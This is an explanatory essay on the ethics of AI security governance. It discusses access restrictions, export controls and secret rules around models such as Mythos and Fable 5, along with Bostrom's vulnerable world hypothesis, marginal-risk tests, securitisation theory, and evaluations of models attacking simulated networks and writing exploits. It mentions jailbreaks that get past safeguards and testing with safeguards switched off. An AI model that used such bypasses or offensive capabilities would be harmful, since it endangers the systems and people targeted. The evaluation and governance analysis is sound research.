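# The Ethics of AI Security Governance: Who Controls Dangerous Capabilities and How Security Rules Are Justified

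## What security rules for AI restrict and why they need justifying

AI security governance is the set of rules by which companies and governments limit access to AI models that could help someone do serious harm. Such models can find flaws in software, assist with dangerous biology or expose weaknesses in encryption. Companies wrote the early rules themselves. In 2019, for example, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages to give people time to assess it, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an essay from the British defence think tank RUSI. By 2026 the models were far more capable, and the United States government had begun to make its own rules.

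### Models, weights and safeguards

The rules mostly concern general-purpose AI, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far.

Training such a model produces an enormous file of numbers, called the model weights, which determine how the model responds to what a user types. Claude Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic has kept from general release because it is so good at finding software flaws, has about 8 trillion of these numbers by industry estimates. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing power can run the model or train it further to change how it behaves.

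Most commercial models, including ChatGPT, are hosted, which means the developer keeps the weights on computers it controls and customers send requests over the internet. Since every request passes through those computers, the developer can refuse some requests, watch for abuse, close an account or switch the whole model off. Anthropic switched off Fable 5, a version of Mythos for general use, in June 2026. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it disabled the model for all its customers on the evening it received a government directive.

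An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, so people can use it without going through a company. Journalists and officials often call such models "open-source", though that term strictly requires more than the weights. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to RUSI. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, starts from the point that developers lose control once they publish weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says such models come with "no undo button". Protective measures built into the model do not help much, because people who hold the weights can remove them relatively easily, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

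Finding software flaws is the usual example of a dual-use capability, one that can be used both to protect and to harm. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used an early version of Mythos to find and patch 271 security flaws. A criminal with the same model who found flaws of that kind first could have used them to break into people's computers. The search is the same in both cases, so a developer cannot train the model to lose the harmful use and keep the protective one.

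Developers instead use safeguards, which are measures that stop a model from helping with specified dangerous requests. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, share a base but have different safeguards. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, described the difference in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*. Mythos gives users working attack code when they ask for it. Anthropic retrained Fable to refuse offensive tasks and put a classifier in front of it, a much simpler program that reads each request and blocks the ones that look malicious.

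Anthropic doubts that any provider can currently rule out jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past a model's safeguards, often just by wording a request a certain way. It therefore monitors how customers use Fable and keeps their data for 30 days, which reduces their privacy. Uncertainty about a model's risks can be reason enough to add safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did so for new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons.

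### Three kinds of security rule

Rules on who may use a model are the most visible kind. Companies often write them as tiered access, which means giving different groups different models, or the same model with different safeguards. Under Project Glasswing, for example, Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos to repair their software. Organisations that a developer admits before or instead of the public are called trusted partners. Governments can also restrict access. The June directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. All such rules require a hosted model, because someone must be able to refuse a user access.

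Other rules restrict who may hold the weights. Developers impose such rules when they decline to publish the weights or guard their servers against theft. States can impose them through export controls, which are legal limits on transferring goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. Timing matters much more for these rules than for rules on use. A company can tighten or relax its list of users from week to week, but a ban on holding weights does little about copies already in circulation if it comes after publication. American officials have so far been hesitant in this area. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, citing people briefed on the matter, that the White House left open models out of its framework for testing advanced AI.

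Other rules restrict what people may say about a model, its abilities or its discoveries. When researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, the companies told the US government and kept their methods to themselves. The rules themselves can also be secret. Under Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The director uses a classified test of their ability to attack and defend computer systems, and outsiders do not know where the threshold lies.

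A single measure can belong to more than one kind. The same executive order provides for the joint selection of trusted partners, which concerns use, and for nondisclosure terms, which concern speech. Rules on weights may also be rules on speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech under American law, and wants any licensing regime for them to include free-speech protections either way. Sorting the rules by kind is still useful because people lose different things under each.

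### What the rules take from people

A rule on use takes away an ability, and with a dual-use model, people can often use that ability to protect themselves. A hospital that is not among the trusted partners cannot scan its own software with the model that a bank on the list is using. The suspension of Fable 5 lasted nineteen days, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, and it reached American customers whom the directive did not cover, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. That case is extreme, but all these rules are aimed at the few people who would misuse a model and also restrict everyone who would have used it harmlessly, and those people are owed a reason.

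Security rules may also reduce competition. RUSI suggests that early cooperation with the US government can give a developer an advantage in winning public contracts, and smaller firms worry about being shut out. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its co-signatories told President Trump that a framework shared only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage and could entrench the large ones. The signatories included both the free-market Americans for Prosperity and the progressive Center for American Progress. Their claim is a prediction, and they offered no measurement of the effect.

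Rules that restrict speech keep knowledge from people, sometimes from those best placed to use it. Outside cryptographers, for example, cannot check or build on a method they have not seen. Keeping the rule itself secret affects more people. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that companies, policymakers, researchers and allied governments outside the process have to guess how the administration will apply its policy.

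People can also lose a say in the decision. Security scholars use "securitisation" to mean presenting an issue as a grave threat, so that exceptional measures outside ordinary politics seem warranted. A RUSI essay applies the term to frontier AI. It accepts that some of these models deserve attention from security officials, but objects that a narrow group is deciding who may use them, on terms that nobody else can see. In *Locked Down*, Leicht gives more weight to the national security risks, which he regards as very real, and thinks "securitisation" should not serve merely as an insult. But he also fears that blind trust in the process would leave frontier AI under the control of intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees.

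A company can usually defend its refusal to sell a product by saying that it takes nothing from anyone. This defense is weaker for a model that can find flaws in widely used software, because by choosing its customers, the company also chooses whose systems get repaired first. A government that orders a company to cut off existing customers cannot use this defense at all.

### Justification and legitimacy

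The people who write these rules generally have the sound aim of preventing attacks. A rule with a sound aim can still be unacceptable, because it can fail in more than one way.

A rule is justified when the reasons for it outweigh what it takes from people. Legitimacy is the right of a person or body to make a decision for others, whether or not the decision is a good one. A passer-by who clamps a dangerously parked car may be correct about the danger but still has no authority to clamp the car. A parliament has the right to pass even a foolish parking law, and drivers have to accept that law while they campaign against it.

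Anthropic made a complaint of each kind in its reply to the June directive. It argued that a narrow jailbreak is no reason to recall a widely used model, which is a dispute about justification. It also wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts, and that this directive did not meet those principles. One could agree with the government about the danger and still agree with Anthropic about the process. Anthropic had sales at stake, so its view of the danger deserves some caution. Its complaint about the process has support from the Atlantic Council, whose analysis is that the United States has no clear, public procedure for restricting a privately developed model.

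An agency with full legal authority can still apply a rule unfairly. It might restrict one company's model and leave alone a rival's model with the same abilities, and the first company's customers could reasonably ask why. If the threshold for a covered frontier model is secret, a developer cannot tell in advance whether it is about to cross it, and a user who loses access as a result cannot show that an official misapplied the test. Under the executive order, agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves disclosure to their discretion.

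All this matters more because the evidence is unclear. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm. Someone therefore has to decide with incomplete evidence. The people affected often cannot judge such a decision on its merits, so it matters more to them that the right body made it and that someone can correct it.

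Rules described as voluntary also need justifying. Executive Order 14409 expressly gives no authority for mandatory licensing, and the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September created no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. But a developer can consent only for itself, and users, smaller competitors and foreign governments may lose access under an agreement they did not join. The developer's own consent can also be less free than it looks, because governments can order what companies now offer voluntarily. RUSI cites the June directive as a reminder of this power.

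### The main events of 2026

On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model, and gave it only to selected partners. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic the export control directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the voluntary testing framework was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the industry accord on internal controls and outside audits. The testing framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it. On 2 December the NSA urged agencies to strengthen their encryption, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen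 defenses*. That month OpenAI and Anthropic issued their joint statement on the weaknesses they had found.

Five questions apply to each of these measures:

- Is the restriction warranted, given the danger and the evidence for it?
- Who decides, and by what right?
- Who is let in, and what do the people outside have a claim to?
- What may the deciders hide, whether rules, reasons or discoveries?
- Who can check their work and put a mistake right?

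## What would justify restricting a dangerous capability

### Harm to people who never agreed to the risk

The usual argument for restricting a capability is that it endangers third parties. People may generally risk their own lives, but they need a much better reason to endanger others. When a developer releases a model that can find software flaws, the developer earns money and its customers get a useful tool. If criminals use the same model to shut down a hospital, its patients are harmed without having agreed to the risk or shared in those benefits.

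Such harm can be accidental. Before the American Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, scientists calculated that the bomb would yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout poisoned islanders living downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The philosopher Nick Bostrom cites the test in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) as a warning that careful experts can miscalculate.

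Lack of consent alone does not justify a restriction. Every driver puts pedestrians at some risk without asking them, so requiring everyone's consent would rule out driving. Restrictions also impose risks on people who never agreed to them, such as the patients of a hospital that is denied access to a capability because it is not a trusted partner. The argument from consent shows that a developer's own willingness to take a risk is not enough, but it does not establish how much risk to others is too much.

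### The vulnerable world argument

Bostrom's own argument for restriction is much more ambitious. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also hold a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back. He argues that if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, secrecy would soon have failed and people would have destroyed many cities.

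Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half for over a decade. The default condition has three features. States cannot watch people closely enough to stop every small group from doing something highly illegal. No global authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

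If one person in a million would use such a weapon, a world of eight billion contains 8,000 people who would. How much damage they do depends on how easy the weapon is to make and how destructive each use is. Bostrom imagines five semi-skilled people working for a year to make a weapon. Civilisation may well survive if they produce one small nuclear bomb, but it probably falls within a few years if they produce a germ that can kill billions from a single release. On this reasoning, help with biological weapons is a better candidate for restriction than help with finding software flaws. Bostrom notes that the cyberattacks of his time were far less destructive than nuclear weapons.

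Nick Bostrom doubts that limiting information or access could provide general protection for a vulnerable world. He calls censorship a stopgap at best, because someone else can rediscover what one scientist keeps quiet. He does support narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that laboratories don't need their own synthesis machines. A hosted AI model works on the same principle. General protection, he argues, would require strong global governance and surveillance of everyone. He describes a world in which everyone wears cameras and microphones around their neck, which he estimates would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world output.

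Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. He says his argument gives a "pro tanto" reason for surveillance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He lists several reasons against it, including that it would help despots.

A more modest idea in the same paper applies more directly to AI. Even if people will eventually invent every dangerous technology, the order of invention matters, and protective technologies should come first where possible. A dual-use model provides protective and dangerous capabilities at the same time, but its developer can still give defenders access first so that they can repair their software before attackers get the model. This supports delaying wider release, but only while defenders are using the time to make repairs.

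Technologists often warn that small groups can do more and more damage with germs, bombs or hacking, a trend that worries many of Bostrom's readers. The economist Robin Hanson doubts this trend in a blog post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, and has yet to see a data series showing it for any such harm. He also worries that very unlikely, extreme cases are a bad guide to policy. A supporter of Bostrom can correctly answer that the record of past attacks would look reassuring right up to the first catastrophic one. But people could say the same about almost any technology, so this answer does not help a regulator decide which models to restrict.

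### The marginal risk test

A decision about a particular model needs a more ordinary test. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, divide the assessment into six steps. They designed these for open-weight models, but the steps make sense for any release. One of their examples was the use of AI to search automatically for software flaws:

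1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here the attackers range from lone hackers to states.
2. Describe the existing risk. Attackers have long used automated tools, such as "fuzzers", which feed a program unexpected inputs until something breaks.
3. Describe the existing defences. Defenders can run the same tools, protect their systems in layers and pay people who report flaws.
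4. Look for evidence that the release would add to the risk, compared with a stated baseline such as web search or a hosted model. In 2024 the researchers knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully automated the search for flaws with open-weight models.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk. Models could improve defenders' tools too, and defenders have better access to their own systems.
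6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low for software flaws but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open-weight models let people with no special skill make such images. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left some steps incomplete. None of the six was enough on its own to show that open-weight models had increased the danger, though this did not make the studies wrong.

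The low rating for software flaws dates from 2024 and depended on the assumptions in the sixth step. Models have improved greatly since then, so anyone who wants to rely on the test now has to run it again. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025.

Comparing each release only with earlier models can also hide a large total increase in harm. Suppose a regulator accepts any release that adds no more than 10% to the harm that earlier models made possible. After ten such releases, the possible harm could be about 2.6 times its original level (1.1^10). Someone therefore has to track the total increase as well as each step.

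### Weighing the harm against the costs

The six steps do not settle whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework has no way to trade benefits against risks, does not count the cost of withholding a model, and misses dangers that nobody has thought of. A decision needs a further comparison. A restriction is worth imposing only if:

added harm prevented > benefits lost + harms of restricting

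Only the added harm that a restriction would stop counts in its favour. The benefits lost include repairs to flaws that excluded defenders would have found. The harms of restricting include enforcement costs, weaker competition and displaced users. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative drive people towards informal channels and foreign providers that are harder to oversee.

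An example with invented numbers shows how the comparison works. A developer can release a flaw-finding model to everyone or limit it to trusted partners for a year. Without the model, the chance of a major attack on hospitals that year is 10%. General release would raise it to 14%. The restriction would prevent three quarters of this increase, since some attackers would find another model. A major attack would do $20 billion of damage, so the expected harm prevented is 0.04 × 0.75 × $20 billion, or $600 million. Excluded defenders would lose protection worth $300 million, and the restriction would do another $100 million of harm. The restriction passes because the $600 million of harm it would prevent is more than the $400 million it would cause.

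The table gives the point at which each input, changed on its own, would reverse the verdict.

| Input | Invented value | Verdict reverses at | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of attack with general release | 14% | 12.7% | about −10% |
| Chance of attack without the model | 10% | 11.3% | about +13% |
| Share of added harm prevented | 75% | 50% | −33% |
| Damage from an attack | $20 billion | $13.3 billion | −33% |
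| Benefits lost | $300 million | $500 million | +67% |
| Harms of restricting | $100 million | $300 million | +200% |

Whether the restriction is justified depends most on the estimated chance of an attack, especially the chance after a general release. The gap between the two attack estimates is small, so a modest error in either one changes it a great deal. If the chance without the model were really 12%, the harm prevented would fall by half to $300 million, and the restriction would no longer be justified. These chances are also the hardest numbers to estimate, because major attacks are rare.

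Extreme harms make the difficulty worse. Suppose the danger were a pandemic that would do $10 trillion of damage, with the other invented numbers unchanged. If general release raised its likelihood by one hundredth of a percentage point, the restriction would prevent $750 million of expected harm, enough to justify it. No one could tell from past events whether a model had changed the risk by so little. Decisions about the worst harms therefore depend mostly on expert judgement, and Hanson's warning about extreme cases applies most strongly to them.

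The inequality tests proportionality, the requirement that a measure do more good than harm. Necessity also requires that no less harmful measure would be enough. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the developer could release the model to everyone with strong safeguards and monitoring, which would prevent 60% of the added harm, or $480 million, at a total cost of $80 million. The full restriction would prevent another $120 million of harm but cost another $320 million, so it is better than an unguarded release but worse than a release with safeguards. A company or government that compares its restriction only with an unguarded release will make the restriction look better than it is.

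### The unilateralist's curse

If each developer applies the test and acts alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody, even if they all use the same test. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the hypothetical example of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think the discovery is too risky to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

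In their model, N people each estimate the value of an action that is in fact harmful. Every estimate contains a random error, and each person acts if their estimate is positive. If each has a probability p of wrongly reaching a positive estimate, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one person acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For six developers who each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a release safe, the chance that at least one releases is 1 − 0.9^6, or about 47%. The model assumes nobody is greedy, but real developers also earn money from releases, which would probably push the figure higher.

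Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. Developers could share their evidence, demand stronger evidence of safety before they act, or accept a joint decision even when they disagree. In the example, a vote would reduce the risk to about 0.1%, the chance that at least four of the six would independently make the same mistake.

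However, developers' errors are probably not independent. Developers use similar tests and read the same research, so if one misses a danger, the others may too. If all six always made the same mistakes, the chance of a release would be only 10%. The curse would be milder, but voting would no longer help, because the vote would also be wrong 10% of the time.

A single gatekeeper, such as a government agency, can still make mistakes. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately silly rule that the tallest person decides. The rule removes the group's bias towards acting but doesn't prevent the tallest person's mistakes. Gatekeepers can also wrongly block a safe release, and giving more of them a veto increases this risk. If six agencies each hold a veto, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, the chance that at least one blocks it is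 47%.

Another objection to the principle is that people who acted alone have often done good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from such mavericks. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably opposed leaking them. An online essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, makes this concession central to its case against the principle. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by suggesting that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that acting alone may have helped mainly because past societies were too deferential.

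The unilateralist's curse is the risk that, when any one of several actors can take an action alone, the one who most overestimates its value will go ahead. Existing institutions often limit this risk already. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects and should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he expected future AI to combine all three. It also matters more when nobody can reverse the action, so the argument for deciding jointly is stronger for publishing model weights, which can't be recalled, than for offering a hosted model.

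### When treating AI as a security threat is justified

Restrictions also affect how a society makes decisions. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitisation in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. In this theory, an issue is securitised only if an audience accepts the claim that it is a grave threat. RUSI sees signs of securitisation in the way people now refer to AI models as "capabilities", and in the British government's decision to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

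The political scientist Rita Floyd asks when securitisation is morally permissible. In E-International Relations' *Interview*, she distinguishes rhetorical securitisation from the full kind, in which someone's behaviour also changes. A minister's speech about dangerous models is rhetorical, whereas the June directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came with an order that Anthropic had to obey. In *Symposium introduction*, Floyd bases her criteria on just war theory, the tradition of argument about when war is permissible and how to fight it.

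Floyd first requires that the threat be real, meaning likely enough and serious enough to destroy something or its essential character. Justifying an AI rule would therefore take evidence that a model could help someone kill many people or disable something like the power supply. Evidence that it makes ordinary fraud cheaper would not be enough. The thing under threat must also be worth protecting, which for Floyd depends on whether it meets basic human needs. Hospitals and power grids qualify, but a company's market share does not. A political order must also respect the needs of outsiders, a condition that is hard to meet for a government that protects its own country's hospitals by leaving foreign ones exposed.

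Right intention means that those who impose the measures sincerely aim to protect what they say they are protecting. Motives are hard to see, but equal treatment of rival companies is a useful sign of sincerity. RUSI thinks the US government singled out Anthropic to display its power. If that was the real motive, it would breach this criterion. But genuine alarm about the jailbreak could have led to the same directive, so the directive alone does not prove bad faith.

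Floyd's version of proportionality is stricter than the inequality above. The expected good must exceed the expected harm, and the only good that counts is protection from the stated threat. So a government could not justify an AI restriction even partly by its advantage to domestic companies. A measure must also have a better chance of success than less harmful alternatives, which for an AI rule include better safeguards, faster software repairs and ordinary legislation.

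Once in force, the measures must meet further criteria. They should address only the threat that prompted them, cause as little harm as possible and respect certain human rights. Floyd holds that once the threat has gone, officials have a duty to withdraw the measures, ideally with a public announcement, and should try to repair the damage. An AI rule could meet this requirement by stating when it will be lifted, for example once the most widely used software has been repaired. A review date would also help, because people rarely declare unprompted that a danger has passed.

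Floyd's list omits two familiar requirements of just war theory, last resort and legitimate authority. She argues that a government may restrict something when the evidence suggests this is the best option, even if it has not tried everything else. In *When is securitization morally required*, however, she makes last resort a condition for a duty to act. She omits legitimate authority because companies, campaigners and other groups outside government can also securitise an issue. A restriction could therefore meet all her criteria even if the body that imposed it had no right to do so.

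Floyd's theory also fits some AI rules better than others. She wrote it for exceptional measures, which most reasonable people would find unacceptable in normal times. In *The morality of security* (Floyd, Loader and colleagues, 2022), a set of responses to her book, Paul Roe and Fiona de Londras object that much security work is routine management. Floyd accepts that her theory does not cover such work. A company's list of trusted partners is closer to routine management than to an emergency, so it needs a weaker justification than an order that cuts off existing customers. Routine measures can still accumulate, especially if nobody withdraws them.

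Securitisation can shut people out of a decision even when the threat is real. Floyd quotes Wæver's view that it inevitably brings "the narrowing of choice" and gives more power to a smaller elite. The criminologist Ian Loader argues that Floyd's criteria may never be considered, because they take time to apply and the people who invoke a threat insist there is no time. Floyd replies that even emergencies usually leave some. In Britain, a fortnight passed between the prime minister first asking people with coronavirus symptoms to stay at home and lockdown taking legal effect. She also points out that the rules of war make governments justify themselves, even though governments often abuse those rules.

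Floyd is right that most AI decisions allow some time for debate. A developer usually knows for weeks before a release what a model can do. But Loader's objection concerns information as well as speed, because a small group may not know enough. Security officials may know the most about the threat, but hospitals, small software companies and independent researchers know more about what they would lose under a restriction and about less burdensome ways to reduce the danger. RUSI worries, for example, that attention to frontier models will distract from basic protections such as secure logins and resistance to phishing. If these people have no say, officials will probably underestimate the burdens of restrictions and impose some that fail the inequality, even when they are right about the threat.

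## How strong the evidence of danger is and who can check it

Since Anthropic held Mythos back, researchers have used several methods to test how well it can attack computer systems. Evidence about biological weapons is harder to get, because researchers can't ask volunteers to build one. In both fields, the people with the best evidence usually stand to gain from how others interpret it.

### Attacks on simulated networks

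The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has them attack simulated computer networks called "cyber ranges". One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, in three of its ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

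The range was easy in some important ways because the model started with network access, nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but said it could not tell how the model would do against strong defences.

The version AISI tested was also weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners, according to *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI. A newer version solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, which the earlier version had failed to solve, in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on general release, solved The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

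By December AISI had a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 23 runs they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

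OpenAI calls its own threshold for this ability "Critical". A model reaches it when it can devise and carry out new attacks on protected targets without help. AISI's findings support the conclusion that both models have reached this threshold, according to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026).

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so ordinary customers should get less help than these results suggest. No human defenders were watching the network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But it thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest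 models could break into some British company networks unaided. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, which would have made the models' task harder.

Reports of actual attacks are less dramatic. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* says the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers exploited known weaknesses and did only what ordinary criminals could already do, but AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. In November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI appeared to have enabled an attack on the government department that pays benefits and pensions, but the government has not said which tools the attackers used. So far this is evidence that AI makes familiar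 attacks more common, not that attackers are doing what the Astra models did in the test.

### Flaws in real software

An attacker who finds a flaw still needs an exploit, which is working code that takes advantage of the flaw. Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview could write exploits for an old version of the Firefox browser, with some of the browser's outer layers of protection removed. The researchers gave the model 50 groups of crashes that an earlier model had found and asked it to turn one of them into an exploit that could run any code the attacker chose. They made five attempts with each group, 250 in all.

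Mythos Preview fully succeeded in 72.4% of attempts, according to *Section 3*, an unofficial transcription of Anthropic's charts. But Anthropic explains that almost every success relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already patched. When Anthropic repeated the test without those flaws, the rate of full success fell to 4.4%. The model still gained at least partial control in about 85% of attempts, about the same as before.

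The 72.4% is therefore a poor guide to how often Mythos could exploit a typical flaw. It does show that the model can pick the best flaw from a large set and exploit it, which matters because an attacker may need only one. Opus 4.6 built an exploit from the same set only twice in several hundred attempts.

Mozilla's 271 repairs are evidence of how well Claude Mythos Preview finds flaws. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Mozilla bases a high rating on the way the program crashes and doesn't usually build an exploit to check. One such flaw is rarely enough to take over Firefox, because the browser has several layers of defence. Even so, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws from all sources in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Flaws were being found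 faster, but Mozilla had seen none that an elite human researcher could not have found, as The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* reports.

### What the sceptics tested

The case for restricting Mythos also depends on its marginal risk. If cheap open-weight models were just as good at finding flaws, keeping Mythos from the public would achieve little. In April, Stanislav Fort tested whether they were. He works at AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws.

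One of Anthropic's headline discoveries was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort isolated the faulty code, added some background and gave it to eight cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight spotted the flaw. Only one of them fully worked out a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system.

This shows that small models can recognise a flaw when someone points them to it, but not that they could have found it among thousands of files. Fort says that his tests do not show open models finding and exploiting the flaw unaided. After he published, a reader gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, and it reported a flaw there too, so its report on the faulty code is weak evidence that it had recognised the flaw. Fort repeated the check with other models, and only one was right about both the faulty and the repaired code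 every time.

The security company Semgrep ran a test closer to Anthropic's original conditions. It gave several models the files containing the two flaws and asked them to look for vulnerabilities, without hints. None found either flaw, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a writer with a background in penetration testing (breaking into systems with the owner's permission). AISLE then built a tool that uses small models to search an entire codebase. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the tool found the FreeBSD flaw repeatedly. The Mythos essay notes that AISLE made no such claim about the OpenBSD flaw. Success evidently depends a lot on the software that directs a model's search, as well as on the model.

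Results from curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, also support the sceptics. Mythos found one minor flaw in it. Fort wrote in a comment on the essay that AISLE's system later found six more that Mythos had missed.

In a June review, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend at building exploits, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. The size of its advance at finding flaws was unclear. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations had risen in April to well over twice their 2025 level, but Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget.

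The December results settle part of this dispute by showing that frontier models can now plan and carry out an attack on a well-protected network by themselves, at least when nobody is monitoring it. They also show that Anthropic is not the only company with such a model. It is still unclear how much better Mythos was than cheap models at finding flaws in April, but that may soon matter less because the NCSC expects open-weight models to match the Astra models' cyber abilities during 2027.

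### Evidence on biological weapons

AISI can let a model attack a simulated network from start to finish, but biologists have no equivalent test for a weapon, so they test related skills. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial of this kind. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five laboratory tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI models were leading ones at the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters turned off.

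Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Nine successes were too few to detect a moderate effect. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or raising it about 2.6 times. Other measures suggest some benefit. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. The researchers later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

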